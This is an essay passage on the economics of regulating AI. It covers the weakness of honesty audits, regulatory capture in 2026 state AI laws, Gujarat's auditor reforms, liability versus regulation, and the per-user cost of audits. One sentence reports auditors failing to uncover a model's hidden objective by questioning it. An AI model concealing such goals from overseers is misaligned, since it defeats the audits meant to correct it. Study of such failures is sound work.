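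His objection applies to most of the remedies here. A regulator that sets a minimum standard for honesty needs a way to measure honesty, and the available tests are poor. Auditors can also miss what they are looking for, as happened to the team that could not find a model's hidden objective by talking to it. A mistaken verdict may leave customers worse off than no verdict, because customers who trust a certificate will do less checking themselves.

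Regulators may also serve the companies they regulate, a problem economists call capture. A developer has millions of dollars at stake in the details of an audit rule, while each of its customers has very little, so the developer has more reason to lobby. Legislators felt this pressure when they wrote the laws of 2026. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped in negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. An earlier version of California's SB 813, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to set minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems, but the final law has no commission.

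Companies often know which rules are unworkable, so their lobbying is not proof of regulatory capture. In Illinois, concerns from Anthropic and others led to amendments clarifying who may conduct audits and what the audits should include, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Clearer qualifications could improve the audits, but they could also suit Anthropic, and an outsider would struggle to tell which effect was larger.

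Supporters of regulation can accept Demsetz's test and still reach a different answer, because the test also rules out comparing a real regulator with a perfect market. In the real market, few customers can detect a hidden sponsor or a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses. To improve on this, a regulator only has to know more than the customers, not more than the provider, and it can compel a provider to open its records, which customers can't do.

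The evidence from Gujarat supports both sides. As a sceptic would predict, the government's original audit programme there gave false reassurance for years. But changing the rules in an experiment fixed much of the problem, and the state's regulator later introduced random assignment of auditors, in 2015.

The remedies also differ in how much a regulator has to know. Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better when companies understand their risks better than the government does, because each company can decide which precautions are worth the cost. Regulation works better when victims can't identify who harmed them or when the damage could exceed what a company can pay. Liability therefore suits an assistant that occasionally deletes someone's photographs, while regulation is better suited to an AI agent that could shut down a hospital network, because its safety is better assessed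 before it causes harm than through lawsuits afterward.

It is cheaper for an auditor to test a model than for every customer to do so. If a thorough audit costs $5 million and the model has 100 million users, the audit costs 5 cents per user. If each user instead spent a minute testing the model, they would spend about 1.7 million hours in total, and most would learn nothing about rare failures. But a mistake by the auditor would mislead all 100 million users, so it would be worth paying a second auditor to repeat part of the work.
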